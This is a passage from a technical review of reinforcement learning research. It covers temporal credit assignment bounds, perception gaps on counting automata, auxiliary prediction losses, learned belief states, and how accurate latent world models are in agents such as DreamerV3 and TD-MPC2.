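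B √Q (c + (1 − c)s)ᵏ.

The limit on an early action's credit falls by a constant proportion with each remaining step. With c = 0.5 and ten steps to go, the last factor is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, for parity and about 0.905¹⁰, or 0.37, for divisibility by five.

Multiplying 0.37 by √5 gives a limit of about 0.82B, but the contribution can never exceed 0.5B because d is at most 1. The formula therefore adds nothing for this task until about 15 steps remain. The limit is loose because it must hold for every policy that ignores the symbols it sees, including one that always plays 0.

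An untrained agent acts almost at random, so its own later actions scramble the state too. Ten random binary digits are equally likely to form any number from 0 to 1,023. Depending on the remainder before those digits, either 204 or 205 of the 1,024 possibilities make the final number a multiple of five. The agent's choice just before the ten digits can therefore change its chance of success by at most 1/1,024, or about 0.001. Credit for early actions is very weak on this task as well, at least when training begins.

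Randomness doesn't have this effect on every machine. If three 0s in a row mean permanent failure, an agent that has already failed has no chance of success, while one that has just played a 1 still has a 30% chance of surviving 16 random symbols. In the six-state software workflow, success and failure are both permanent, so the largest difference between states in the chance of success remains 1 however many random symbols follow. In these tasks, an action that decides between success and failure can still affect the reward much later.

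### Delay is not the main problem

A long wait for the reward doesn't necessarily slow learning. *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) analyses an agent that chooses a series of velocities to reach a target and is rewarded mostly for where it finishes. Learning time can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions in which the agent moves, but it doesn't grow with the number of steps. The agent first learns to reach the target and then straightens its path.

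In this model the final position is the sum of all the movements, so an early movement changes it as much as a late one. In parity, random symbols remove an early action's effect on the expected reward. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also distinguishes actions with delayed effects from actions with little influence, and lists highly random transitions as one cause of low influence.

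In *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, Arumugam, Henderson and Bacon (2021) propose measuring how much information an agent's actions carry about its later return. They point out that adding a constant to every reward would give the agent feedback at each step without making the task any easier. If the agent plays at random on parity, then, given the current state, its final action carries one bit of information about the reward and its earlier actions carry none.

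But weak credit for early actions can't fully explain why parity is hard to learn, because only the final choice has to be right. The agent has to learn to make that choice depend on every symbol so far. The reward depends strongly on that choice, but an agent that hasn't yet learned to count can't tell whether 0 or 1 is right.

*Transformers with RL or SFT Provably Learn Sparse Boolean Functions, But Differently* (Lyu, Jia et al., 2025) analyses a version of this problem in which a network must learn the parity of an unknown subset of n input bits. There are 2ⁿ possible subsets. If the network is rewarded only for its final answer, the gradient is almost the same whichever subset is correct. The squared difference between the gradient for one subset and the mean gradient over all subsets is, on average, at most M/2ⁿ, where M limits how sensitive the network's output is to its parameters.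 For 32 bits, this bound is M divided by about 4.3 billion.

They also prove that a simplified one-layer transformer can learn the task in a single update if it gets a reward for each intermediate step. The task is therefore hard to learn from the final reward alone because that reward doesn't show the network which intermediate results are right.

Allchin's parity task is easier in some respects. The count includes every symbol, so the agent doesn't have to find the relevant ones, and a recurrent network applies the same rule at each step. Some of his training episodes have only four symbols, which makes the rule easier to discover. The hardness result doesn't apply directly to such a network, but it may help explain why learning can be slow even at the last step, where the choice matters most.

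### How an agent can escape the bound

Allchin's bound assumes that the agent's later actions don't depend on its earlier ones or on the symbols that follow them. This is true of an agent that plays at random, but not of one that has learned to react to what it sees. In parity, an agent can remember a random symbol and play the same symbol on a later turn. Two 1s or two 0s leave the parity unchanged, so the second symbol cancels the first, and the early action affects the final reward again.

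To do this, the agent only needs to remember a recent symbol, not the running count. It might learn this simple habit first and then start to receive useful credit for earlier actions. The network also uses the same parameters at every step, so what it learns from its last few actions can improve how it processes earlier symbols.

Allchin describes the bound as a bottleneck near the start of training, not a proof that learning is impossible. His results rule out impossibility, since PPO agents learned nearly all of the state for divisibility by three, which is a permutation automaton.

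The bound also doesn't explain why larger counters are harder. The agents learned far less of the state when the divisor was eleven than when it was three. But under random play, the difference between states halves with each symbol for every odd divisor, so the credit for early actions is equally weak in both cases. Other possible causes are that a larger counter has more transitions to learn and that random play reaches an accepting state less often.

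### A test on 153 new machines

An explanation based on a few designed tasks could easily fit only those tasks. Allchin therefore generated random transition tables with three to seven states and two or three symbols, and discarded machines on which random play was nearly optimal.

Very few random machines are permutation automata, in which no symbol merges any states. With five states and two symbols, the chance is (5!/5⁵)², or about 1 in 680. *On the probability of being synchronizable* (2013) proves that a large random machine with two symbols almost always has a reset word, and that the chance of its having none is roughly inversely proportional to the number of states. A simple random sample would have contained hardly any of the machines Allchin most wanted to test, so he included many more of them. He began with 33 machines and later added 120 from a separate random seed.

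Before training any agents, he used the transition tables to predict which machines would have a perception gap. Under his original rule, a machine would have a gap if it was a permutation automaton and had low control leverage, meaning that partial control allowed only a small share of full control's improvement over random play.

For divisibility by five, random play succeeds 20% of the time and full control always succeeds. An agent that controls half the steps can reach about 55%, a leverage of roughly 0.43. The idea was that agents would have more trouble learning the state if knowing it barely helped them steer the machine.

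He then trained agents on each machine and compared his predictions with the perception gaps he found. The table shows the results for only the permutation part of the rule.

| | Perception gap | State readable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation automata | 86 | 17 | 103 |
| Other machines | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| All machines | 106 | 47 | 153 |

A perception gap occurred in 83% of the permutation automata (95% confidence interval 75% to 89%) and in 40% of the others. The rate for permutation automata was almost the same in the two batches (19 of 23 in the first and 67 of 80 in the second), and it remained fairly stable when Allchin varied the probe and the cutoff. On small machines like these, being a permutation automaton is a good sign that agents will fail to learn the state.

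Only 2 of the 106 gaps came with a normalised reward of at least 0.85, so the warning applies mostly to agents that fail at the task and rarely to agents that succeed through a shortcut.

Once the agents have been trained, low reward predicts a perception gap at least as well as the permutation rule does. Of the 125 machines with reward below 0.85, 104 had a gap, the same 83% as for the permutation rule, and the reward rule misses only two gaps while the permutation rule misses 20. However, one can apply the permutation rule before training any agents.

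### Where the explanation fails

Control leverage had looked promising as a predictor of difficulty on the 15 designed tasks. Allchin called a task hard if also training agents to predict the true state raised their reward by at least 0.20. Every hard task was a permutation automaton with a leverage of 0.50 or less. The two easy permutation automata, divisibility by three and a workflow about reconciling accounts, had leverages of 0.54 and 0.52. So the split between hard and easy permutation automata depended on a difference of about 0.02 between a handful of tasks.

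The two-part rule did not work on the random machines. Allchin sampled permutation automata with low and high leverage separately, and perception gaps occurred in 56 of 65 machines in one group and 30 of 38 in the other. The rule wrongly classified most of the high-leverage machines as easy, so it missed many of the gaps.

One likely reason is that leverage measures how much an agent could gain if it already knew the state. An agent that hasn't learned the state can't collect that gain and may get no hint of how to start learning it. Allchin now uses leverage only as a rough guide to how severe the problem is among permutation automata, based on a rank correlation of −0.83 between leverage and the benefit of learning to predict the state across only seven designed tasks.

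The permutation property is a warning sign of a perception gap, but 20 of the 50 machines without the property also had gaps. Allchin looked at other structural properties, such as how quickly random symbols mix the states and how many states a sequence of symbols can merge, but none of them picked out those 20 machines.

The credit argument mostly fails for these 20 machines, because differences between their states still affect the chance of success under random play. Some agents earned a high reward without a state that any probe could read, so they seem to have found shortcuts. Others failed to learn the task. Nobody has a structural explanation for this group yet.

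The totals also depend on how Allchin chose the machines. Permutation automata account for 86 of the 106 perception gaps, or 81%, but they also make up two-thirds of the sample. The kind he expected to be hardest makes up only about 1% of random machines that pass his filter. If 2% of machines were permutation automata, and the gap rates stayed at 83% for them and 40% for the rest, 10,000 machines would have about 167 gaps in permutation automata and 3,920 in the others. Permutation automata would then account for only 4% of all gaps. The 83% rate is less sensitive to the mix of machines because it covers only permutation automata and the two leverage groups had similar rates.

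### Checksums and business processes

Random transition tables may have little in common with the tasks people want agents to do. To find more realistic machines, Allchin wrote programs for two checking rules, generated sequences labelled as valid or invalid, and used an algorithm to infer an automaton from each set of examples. One rule tests whether a binary number is divisible by seven, and the other is the product-barcode checksum. Both inferred automata were permutation automata.

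A checksum task almost has to make the hidden state hard to learn from reward, because the agent must keep an exact running total. A checksum is meant to detect a mistyped digit anywhere in a number, so the effect of each digit must last to the end. If later digits could merge the states that the right and wrong digits lead to, the error would go undetected.

For divisibility by seven, PPO agents had the same reward and probe gap as on the designed version of the task. The algorithm had recovered the same seven-state machine, so the match confirms that the algorithm works but adds no new kind of task. The two rules show that permutation automata exist in ordinary software, but not how common these automata are, because Allchin chose checksums with this structure in mind.

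He also applied the method to seven public event logs, which record the steps of real cases. They cover procurement, sepsis treatment, hospital billing, building permits, traffic fines and two loan-application processes. None produced a permutation automaton, and the agents learned all seven without a perception gap. Five logs produced two-state machines in which a case succeeds once it reaches a certain point and stays successful afterwards. In the other two, the outcome is decided late.

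Research on workflow nets, which are diagrams that represent a process by moving tokens from place to place, gives an independent reason to expect this pattern. *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells* (Barbaro, Varricchione and colleagues, 2025) considers nets in which no place ever holds more than one token, every case can be finished cleanly and no step is useless. The set of complete runs that such a net allows is always "star-free", which means that it can't depend on counting in cycles. After enough repetitions of any sequence of steps, one more repetition doesn't affect whether the run is valid. Parity is not star-free, because one more 1 always changes the result.

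A well-formed workflow of this kind therefore can't require an even number of approvals, or a number of revisions divisible by three. This rules out permutation automata with more than one state, once any redundant states have been merged. The proof treats every step in the diagram as distinct, but several steps may share a name in a real log. It also covers only the order of the steps, not the data they handle. A simple sequence of steps may still require the amounts on a set of invoices to add up, and an agent that has to keep that total in memory faces a counting task.

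The logs are weak evidence that real workflows are easy to learn. Even if Allchin had picked the seven at random, finding no gaps among them would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 35%. A two-state machine may capture whether a case has passed some decisive step, but an agent working in a hospital or a procurement department would have to keep track of much more. Agents may also fail to learn the state in a workflow without the permutation property, since 20 of the 50 random machines without it had perception gaps.

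## Which training signals make a network represent the state?

When reward fails to teach a network the hidden state, an experimenter can give the network something else to learn. An auxiliary loss is an extra prediction task trained alongside reward. The network gets an additional output, which reads the same activations as the policy, and training minimises

policy loss + w × prediction loss,

where w sets how much the prediction counts. Reducing the prediction error changes the activations, and the policy can then use whatever they have come to contain. The agent no longer needs the extra output once training is over.

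### Remedies for a counting task

Allchin tried several remedies on divisibility by five, where his ordinary PPO agents reached only about half of the reference probe gap. The most direct was to train the network to predict the true remainder at every step. This brought the agents close to perfect play, but it requires the experimenter to already know the hidden state.

The agents also seem to use the state they learn this way. Allchin edited the activations of seven such agents, on various tasks, so that the activations indicated a different state. The agent's preferred action changed to the one that suited the new state in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random edits of the same size.

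A designer who doesn't know the state can train the network to predict observations instead. Allchin first had agents on the parity and divisibility-by-three tasks predict the current symbol. This didn't help and sometimes lowered the reward. Half of the symbols are random and the agent chooses the rest, so a network can predict them about as well as possible without tracking the state.

He then added an observation that partly reveals the state. At every step, the agent sees a label from 0 to 4. The label is the true remainder with 10% probability and random otherwise, but the agent can't tell which. A random label is sometimes right by luck, so the label matches the remainder 28% of the time and is each of the other four numbers 18% of the time. In some runs, the network also had to predict each label before seeing it, which it can do better than chance only if it has information about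 the remainder.

The table shows the average results for divisibility by five. The ranges are standard deviations between runs, except in the second row, where they are 95% confidence intervals.

| Change | Runs | Reward | Probe gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (comparison runs) | 3 | 0.50 ± 0.22 | 0.17 ± 0.16 |
| None (main runs) | 5 | 0.72 ± 0.25 | 0.24 ± 0.16 |
| Predict the true remainder | 5 | 0.98 | 0.47 |
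| See and predict a purely random label | 3 | 0.50 ± 0.24 | 0.14 ± 0.16 |
| See the partly revealing label | 5 | 0.90 ± 0.07 | 0.38 ± 0.02 |
| See and predict the partly revealing label | 5 | 0.93 ± 0.04 | 0.47 ± 0.02 |
| Add a "hold" action | 3 | 0.89 ± 0.09 | 0.27 ± 0.04 |

Seeing the label accounts for most of the improvement. Compared with a random label, it raised the reward by 0.40 and the probe gap by 0.24. Also predicting the label added only 0.03 to the reward and 0.09 to the gap. However, there were only three random-label runs, and they varied widely. With the five main runs as the baseline instead, the label added 0.14 to the gap and the prediction task still added 0.09. The prediction task could therefore account for about a quarter or about two-fifths of the total gain in the gap, depending on the baseline.

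Predicting the label mattered more in long episodes. When episodes had 65 to 128 symbols, agents that only saw the label earned 0.61, and agents that also predicted it earned 0.80 (± 0.14).

An agent that can count doesn't need the label, because the symbols already determine the remainder. The label probably helps by making counting easier to learn. An agent that cannot count yet can still earn slightly more reward by reacting to the latest label, and training can build on that improvement. The agents clearly learned more than this, because copying the latest label would beat guessing by only 0.08 if all five remainders are equally common, and the measured gap was 0.38.

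This was the least accurate label Allchin tested, apart from the purely random one, so an even less accurate label might be enough to make the network represent the state.

The "hold" action is a third symbol that leaves the remainder unchanged. Adding it makes the machine easier to control, though the machine is still a permutation automaton. The best possible success rate rises from about 55% to 62%, and the agents' success rate roughly doubles, from about 27% to 55%. Some of this improvement probably comes from the environment, which now sometimes chooses "hold" at random and so disturbs the remainder less often.

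Agents with the hold action earned almost the same normalised reward as agents that saw the label, but their probe gap was 0.11 lower. This may exaggerate the difference in how well their networks represented the state, because an agent that keeps the machine at remainder 0 makes the remainder easier to guess, which limits how far the probe can beat guessing.

### One direction for each independent prediction

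A variable can be missing from a network for several reasons. In *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, Vakalis (2026) asks whether any training signal could identify the variable, whether a simple probe can find it in the trained network, and, if several signals could teach it to the network, which one does. An object's colour may be visible in every image, while a network has to remember an instruction that appears only once. Friction never appears in an image, but a network can infer it from how things move. A reward or an auxiliary loss can also teach a network to represent a variable.

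Vakalis's main experiment used a network modelled on DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment partly by reconstructing the images it sees. Four slowly changing numbers determined part of each image, and a large distracting pattern filled much of the rest. A linear readout of the image could recover the four numbers with an R² of about 0.85. (R² is the share of a variable's variation that the readout explains, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.)

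The network has a recurrent memory and a second part, z, whose contents Vakalis measured. When the network was trained only to reconstruct images, z mostly held the distracting pattern. Vakalis then added an output that had to predict combinations of the four numbers. When this output could read both the recurrent memory and z, it got the numbers from the memory, and z still lacked them. When it could read only z, training brought the numbers into z.

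If L is the list of four numbers and the targets are the weighted sums UᵀL, the number of independent predictions is

rank(UᵀΣU),

where Σ describes how the four numbers vary together. In the form example, the number of saved pages is one weighted sum. A network can predict it without knowing which pages the site has saved. Predicting twice that number as well adds nothing independent, but predicting separately whether page three is saved does. Training still adds all the errors into a single loss, so the size of the loss doesn't show how many independent predictions it contains.

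Vakalis found that the number of directions brought into z equalled the number of independent targets, from one to four. A single target still brought in only one direction when it was given as much weight as the larger sets. When Vakalis shuffled the targets so that they no longer matched the images, the effect disappeared, which rules out the extra output itself as the cause.

The same pattern appeared when the targets went through the part of the network that predicts value. The R² for all four numbers together rose from 0.11 with one target to 0.27, 0.47 and 0.55 as the number of targets increased. The total loss from these predictions also rose, so part of the improvement could come from stronger training pressure. But the test with a heavily weighted single target suggests that extra pressure doesn't make the network represent more directions.

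A model can be good enough for one value function and still leave out most of the state. With a single value target, for example, the R² was 0.49 for the combination the network had to predict, but only 0.10 across all four state numbers. With all four numbers as targets, the overall R² was 0.77.

Vakalis's count applies to targets that are weighted sums. A single reward can depend on the state in more complicated ways, so the count does not rule out Allchin's result, in which agents learned nearly all of a three-state counter from one reward. An agent also has to estimate its chance of reward at different times, so one final reward gives it several different predictions to learn. In divisibility by five, for example, a remainder of 1 has no chance of reward with one symbol left, but with two left it has the same chance as a remainder of 0.

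Even these predictions don't separate every state. Remainders 1 and 3 have the same chance of success under perfect play no matter how many symbols are left, so a network trained only to predict success doesn't need to distinguish them. An agent that chooses symbols may need to, because the two remainders can require different choices.

### When supervision adds nothing, and when it is necessary

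Extra targets matter only for information that the network would otherwise lack. In another of Vakalis's environments, each observation directly showed all four numbers. Networks that learned only to reconstruct observations represented all four, and so did networks that also predicted one value or a full set of values. In every matched pair of runs, predicting one value achieved at least 90% of the return achieved by predicting the full set. Reconstruction was enough to teach the networks the whole state, so this experiment doesn't show that a single reward can teach it.

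Memory can also give a network information without help from the reward. The network remembered a cue that disappeared before it was useful, whatever the training target, though less reliably after a longer delay. In another environment, the network inferred a constant that no single image revealed, using only how the observations changed over time. It could no longer infer the constant when Vakalis hid the record of actions.

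In a different environment, Vakalis trained five networks only to predict the next observation, then probed them for a similar constant, which set how strongly each value of a signal depended on the previous one. None of the networks contained the constant anywhere Vakalis probed. Probes for other information worked in the same places, so the probes were not at fault. The training data did contain evidence of the constant. No single observation revealed it, but a linear readout of the products of successive observations recovered it with an R² of 0.81.

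Knowing the constant would have reduced the training loss by only about 0.3%. This could explain why the networks didn't learn it, and it fits Nayebi's bound on what an agent must remember. But the result comes from an exploratory analysis of one kind of environment, and it doesn't show how small the gain from knowing something must be before a network fails to learn it.

When Vakalis added an output that had to predict the constant, one network learned it with an R² of 0.78. A second network memorised the training episodes and learned nothing that worked on new ones. Increasing the weight of the prediction tenfold fixed this and raised the second network's R² to 0.73.

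Extra weight helped here because the target was the missing constant itself. In the experiment with four numbers, extra weight on a single target couldn't help because that target didn't depend on the missing directions. Before increasing a loss's weight, a designer should therefore check whether a network could minimize that loss without the missing variable.

### Two routes to the same variable

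A network can sometimes get the same variable by two routes. Vakalis built an environment in which a network could read a constant directly from individual observations or infer it from how the environment responded to known actions. Each route worked when it was the only one available. Vakalis then measured how much the loss would rise without each route, and chose two settings that ranked the routes in opposite orders. Before training, Vakalis predicted that the network would use whichever route's absence would raise the loss more.

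The network used the direct route in every run of both settings. When the direct route was missing, the same kind of network could recover the constant through the indirect route with an R² of 0.90 in the setting where losing the indirect route would have hurt performance more. How much losing a route would hurt performance therefore didn't predict which route the network would use.

A recurrent network trained on the same data also favoured the direct route. The R² for the indirect route was slightly below zero, but information from that route still improved the network's predictions a little. A linear probe can therefore fail even when a network has some information about a variable.

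The outcome can also depend on the random seed. Near the point where the indirect route starts to work, Vakalis trained 20 networks that differed only in their seeds. None had passed the threshold for detecting the constant after 4,000 steps, but nine had passed it after 16,000.

Allchin's partly revealing label similarly gives an agent two ways to find the remainder. The agent can work it out from the symbols or combine many noisy labels. Both methods need the transition rule, because the remainder changes at every step, but only the first works without labels. A good probe reading doesn't show which method the agent uses. To find out, one could replace all the labels with random ones after training and measure how much the reward and probe gap fall.

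### Wear and dirt in a jet engine

In the automaton experiments, reward and prediction can both train an agent to represent the same state. *Reward, or the Observation Stream?* (2026) describes a case in which they trained an agent to represent different parts of the hidden state. The agent maintains a simulated turbofan engine and sees only noisy sensor readings. The hidden state consists of wear, which increases slowly, and fouling, a layer of dirt that masks the wear. Maintenance removes the fouling.

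An encoder is the part of a network that turns observations into internal activations. The experimenters trained one encoder with PPO. It tracked the fouling, because the agent had to respond to fouling, but lost information about the wear. They trained another encoder without reward, using a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which learns to predict its own summary of missing or future observations instead of the raw readings. This encoder recovered the wear better but was insensitive to the fouling.

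This fits the theory that training on reward preserves information that affects the agent's actions and can discard the rest. It also shows that a network trained to predict observations doesn't necessarily learn the whole state, since the predictive encoder didn't represent fouling even though fouling affected the sensors. What such a network learns depends on what it is trained to predict and how it summarises its observations.

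The best way to combine JEPA and PPO was to train the encoder with JEPA, freeze it, and then train a policy on top with PPO. The resulting agent matched ordinary PPO on the default reward and had better information about the wear. Training on both objectives at once worked less well, which suggests that the two signals interfered with each other.

It is surprising that the agent with the frozen encoder succeeded, because that encoder was insensitive to the fouling that a good policy supposedly needs. Perhaps the encoder still kept enough information about the fouling for the policy to use, or perhaps a policy can do well on the default reward with less of that information than the PPO encoder had learned. In either case, comparing rewards alone would not have shown that the two agents encoded different information about the engine.

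### Beliefs learned by predicting reward

Allchin's main tasks leave no uncertainty about the hidden state, but in many other tasks an agent can only estimate it. In *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (2023), Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues asked whether a network would learn a belief state if it only had to predict reward.

In a simulated experiment, mice smelled an odour and usually received a drink between 1.2 and 2.8 seconds later. In one version the drink always came. In the other, it failed to come on 10% of trials, with no signal to the mouse that it had been left out. The hidden state in the second version includes whether a drink is still on its way. The probability that it is starts at 90% just after the odour, falls to about 79% if two seconds pass without a drink, and is zero after 2.8 seconds.

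The network was a GRU with 50 units. It estimated the value at each step and learned by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each estimate to be consistent with the next reward and the next estimate. The network never received the belief state and took no actions.

Hennig and colleagues then fitted a linear readout to predict the belief state, a list of probabilities for 25 states, from the activations. The average R² was 0.61 for the version in which the drink always came and 0.67 for the other. Before training, the same networks had averages of 0.38 and 0.41. Training on reward prediction therefore made the activations more like beliefs, but the untrained networks already carried much of the information by chance.

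The network had good reason to learn something related to beliefs. In this task, the correct value is a weighted sum of the probabilities,

V = Σ b(k) V(k),

where b(k) is the probability of state k and V(k) is the value of being in it. But the network needed only the sum, not the 25 separate probabilities. Networks with just two units predicted value accurately, and their activations resembled the belief state much less than those of larger networks. Accurate reward prediction was therefore possible without a full belief state.

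With suitable initial settings, the activations of an untrained recurrent network retained information about recent observations for long enough that a trained linear readout could recover both the value and the beliefs. A successful linear readout therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned anything about its task.

To avoid this problem, Hennig and colleagues also examined how the activations changed over time. In the version with omissions, if no drink arrives on time, the belief should soon return to the resting state it has between trials. The trained networks' activations did the same, usually soon after the last possible reward time. The best untrained networks took about 200 steps to settle after an odour, compared with 15 steps for the correct belief. They also took about as long to settle after a reward as after an odour, whereas every trained network had a longer memory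 for the odour than for the reward, as the task required.

In a second task, the size of the drink stayed the same for a block of five trials and was then chosen again at random. Between trials, the trained networks kept separate patterns of activity for large and small drinks, so they carried information about the current block. These patterns merged if nothing happened for long enough, but they stayed separate through waits as long as those in the training data.

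### Beliefs without excess memory

*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) reached a less favourable conclusion about training on reward. The paper compared two meta-learning agents, which train on many related tasks so that they can adapt to a new one using only their memory. One agent learned from reward alone. The other used a recurrent network to compress its history into a small layer, and learned to predict the next observation and reward from that layer. Its policy took this layer as input, but training on reward didn't change the layer or the recurrent network. The reward-only agent had a layer of the same size.

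In one task, an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown chances of paying out. If it plays the same machine twice, a win followed by a loss leads to the same belief about those chances as a loss followed by a win. A network that records the order of the results has enough information to calculate this belief. But the order cannot be recovered from the belief, so the network stores more than it needs.

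Kuo and colleagues therefore trained networks to translate the agent's activations into the correct belief state and back. They measured the error in each direction, and also how much return the agent lost if it acted on the translated state. Accurate translation from activations to beliefs shows that the agent has the necessary information, and accurate translation back shows that it doesn't also store irrelevant details of its history. Even untrained recurrent layers did well at translation from activations to beliefs, for much the same reason as the untrained networks in Hennig and colleagues' study.

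Both agents came close to the best possible return on the slot machines, including those whose chances of winning changed over time, so reward alone was enough to teach a good policy. But the predictive agent's small layer was closer to the correct belief state. The clearest difference was that translating beliefs into activations was less accurate for the reward-only agent, whose memory was less compact.

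Prediction also improved the return when information was hard to find. In one task, one slot machine paid 5 and nine paid 1. An eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount revealed which machine paid 5. Playing the eleventh machine earned 0.55 on average, compared with 1.4 for choosing one of the others at random, but the agent could then earn 5 every time. The reward-only agent learned to play the informative machine first but did not consistently use what it revealed. Only the predictive agent learned the best policy.

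The predictive agent also did better in the hardest version of a task in which the agent must avoid a door with a tiger behind it. The tiger sometimes moves, and the agent can give up some reward to listen for it but may hear it behind the wrong door. In another test, agents trained with listening that was 70% accurate were tested with listening that was 80% accurate, without further training. The predictive agent's average return was −15.9, close to the best possible, and the reward-only agent's was −25.6.

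Besides learning to predict, the predictive agent had a penalty that discouraged its small layer from storing more than it needed. Without the penalty, its activations were further from the correct beliefs on most tasks, and much further in the task with the informative machine. Some of the compactness may therefore come from the penalty and not from prediction. Kuo and colleagues found little consistent benefit from letting reward shape the recurrent network as well, so prediction and the penalty together were enough.

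### Do the two studies conflict?

Hennig and colleagues found that predicting reward made activations more like beliefs, while Kuo and colleagues found that reward often failed to produce compact beliefs. These results are compatible, partly because the studies measured different things. Hennig and colleagues used a linear readout to test whether activations contain the belief state, and a network can pass this test even if it also stores irrelevant history. Kuo and colleagues used a reverse translation designed to detect that irrelevant history. Their reward-only agents could therefore have failed the test even if the correct beliefs could be calculated from their activations.

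The training also differed. Hennig and colleagues' network learned to predict a quantity at every step, so even training on "reward alone" was a prediction task. Kuo and colleagues' reward-only agent had to learn how to act at the same time, and its choices affected what it observed. If it never learned to use an informative action, it got little practice at updating its beliefs from the result. Hennig and colleagues' network didn't have this problem because its outputs had no effect on the odours or drinks. They suggest that an agent's policy could affect how closely its activations resemble beliefs, since it may learn little about states it rarely visits.

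The odour tasks were also simpler. Value was a weighted sum of the belief state's probabilities, and most of the states were time steps in a chain. A recurrent network can keep track of time fairly easily, even before training. In the task with the informative machine, the agent had to decode an arbitrary number and remember the answer, and the reward-only agent fell short in both its beliefs and its return.

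A direct comparison would train networks on the same task with reward prediction, policy learning or observation prediction, and apply both measures to each network. The difference also matters for Allchin's results, because his linear probe tests only whether the state can be read from the activations. An agent that stored the state along with a long record of irrelevant symbols would pass. Predictive training could make that agent's memory more compact without changing how well the probe recovers the state.

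## Do the findings hold for learned world models and language-model agents?

Allchin's probes test whether an agent represents the current state, but not whether it has a world model. Some larger agents learn a dynamics model, a part of the network that predicts the result of each action, and use it to plan. Experimenters can measure the accuracy of those predictions and compare it with the agent's return.

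*Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) made this comparison for three systems that predict their own future activations. DreamerV3 learns from reward and from reconstructing its observations, while TD-MPC2 learns from reward without reconstructing them. LeWM, like the encoder trained without reward in the jet-engine study, learns only to predict, and a separate planner chooses the actions. The tasks were to swing up a pendulum, swing up a pole by moving a cart (CartPole), and move a two-jointed arm to a target (Reacher). Each model received either the exact physical state or images. A single image doesn't show velocity, so the models trained on images had to infer it from movement across images.

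To test the predictions, the experimenters start the dynamics model from the activations at the beginning of an episode and give it the next H actions, but no further observations. It predicts the activations ẑ(H) at the end. The encoder, which receives the real observations, produces the activations z(H) for the same moment. Latent rollout consistency (LRC) compares the two:

LRC(H) = R²( z(H), ẑ(H) ).

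A score of 100% below means perfect prediction. Activations that carry little information are easy to predict, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also trained probes to read positions and velocities from the activations.

The agents didn't need accurate predictions to earn a high return, and accurate short-range predictions didn't guarantee one. TD-MPC2 did well on CartPole whether it learned from exact states or from images, although its LRC after 10 steps was 97% with states and only 30% with images. With images, LeWM had an LRC of 97% after 10 steps, but its return was only 151, compared with 757 with exact states. Swinging up the pole takes more than 30 steps, so good short-range predictions were not enough to plan the whole movement.

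The probes recovered positions accurately from almost all the models, but velocities less accurately, especially in models trained on images. When the experimenters supplied the true velocities, TD-MPC2's LRC after 10 steps rose from 30% to 81%, while its return hardly changed. But DreamerV3's LRC fell from 64% to 38%, so missing velocities explain only part of the problem.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also examined a single large TD-MPC2 model trained on 30 control tasks. Across the tasks, the rank correlation between reward and LRC was −0.11, with a rough 95% interval from −0.45 to 0.26, which makes a strong positive relationship unlikely. Like Allchin's correlations, this one compares different tasks, and the relationship could be closer among agents on the same task.

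Planning can succeed even when the LRC is low. In another test, a planner used the true CartPole simulator, with noise added to either its estimate of the current state or its predictions. Noise in the state estimate could ruin the LRC because small initial errors grew over a long prediction, but the reward stayed high because the planner kept restarting from a new estimate. Noise in the predictions lowered the reward but left the current state perfectly readable, so a probe would have missed the fault.

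### Planning with the dynamics alone

TD-MPC2 normally plans only three steps ahead and uses a learned value estimate for everything after that. To find out how much the dynamics model contributes, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the reward, value and policy parts and planned with the frozen dynamics alone. A probe translated each predicted set of activations into a physical state, and the planner searched for actions that kept those states close to the goal, such as an upright pole.

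With models trained on exact states, this planner scored about 900 on both swing-up tasks, as high as the complete agent, but it had to look 20 to 50 steps ahead. With models trained on images, it reached only about 550 on Pendulum and 400 on CartPole, because prediction errors built up over these longer plans. Both versions solved Reacher, where looking one step ahead is enough.

The complete image-trained agents therefore succeeded on the swing-up tasks partly because their learned values made up for poor predictions. This fits the idea of value equivalence, since an agent trained for one reward needs a model good enough for that reward rather than an accurate simulator. Some of the drop may come from the probe, which was trained on activations from real observations and may decode predicted activations incorrectly once they have drifted.

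Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples to the assumption that successful control implies an accurate model, and do not claim that all such systems fail in this way.

### A readable ball in an unreliable game

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) probed two world models trained on the video games Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each frame into 16 tokens (discrete codes) and predicts the next tokens with a transformer. DIAMOND generates the next frame with a diffusion model, which starts from noise and gradually removes it.

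The table gives the best R² from a linear probe for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout and for ball position in Pong.

| World model | Breakout | Pong |
|---|---|---|
| IRIS | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| DIAMOND | 0.81 | 0.98 |

The ball is a better test than the paddle or the score. In Breakout, a linear probe on the raw pixels could already find the paddle and the score almost perfectly, but for the ball it did worse than guessing the average position. The world models therefore made the ball's position easier for a linear probe to read. Most of this improvement came from processing the current frame, since IRIS's image encoder alone reached 0.83 in Breakout.

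Zhang then shifted the activations in one layer of IRIS along the direction that the probe associated with each variable. Larger shifts changed the model's predictions for Breakout more, with a correlation of about 0.97. This correlation is weak evidence for Zhang's conclusion that the model uses these representations, because a larger shift in almost any direction would probably change the predictions more, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The test also measured how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to the right place. Allchin's test was more informative because it measured a specific change in action and included random edits of the same size.

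A world model can simulate a game badly even when the ball's position can be read from it. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained five agents, including DreamerV3 and DIAMOND, then froze each agent's world model and trained a new policy entirely inside it. Pong scores run from −21 to 21. In the real game, the original DIAMOND agent averaged 19.7, but the new policy averaged −9.6. For STORM, the score fell from 18.7 to −21.0. In the simulated games, balls vanished or reversed direction for no reason.

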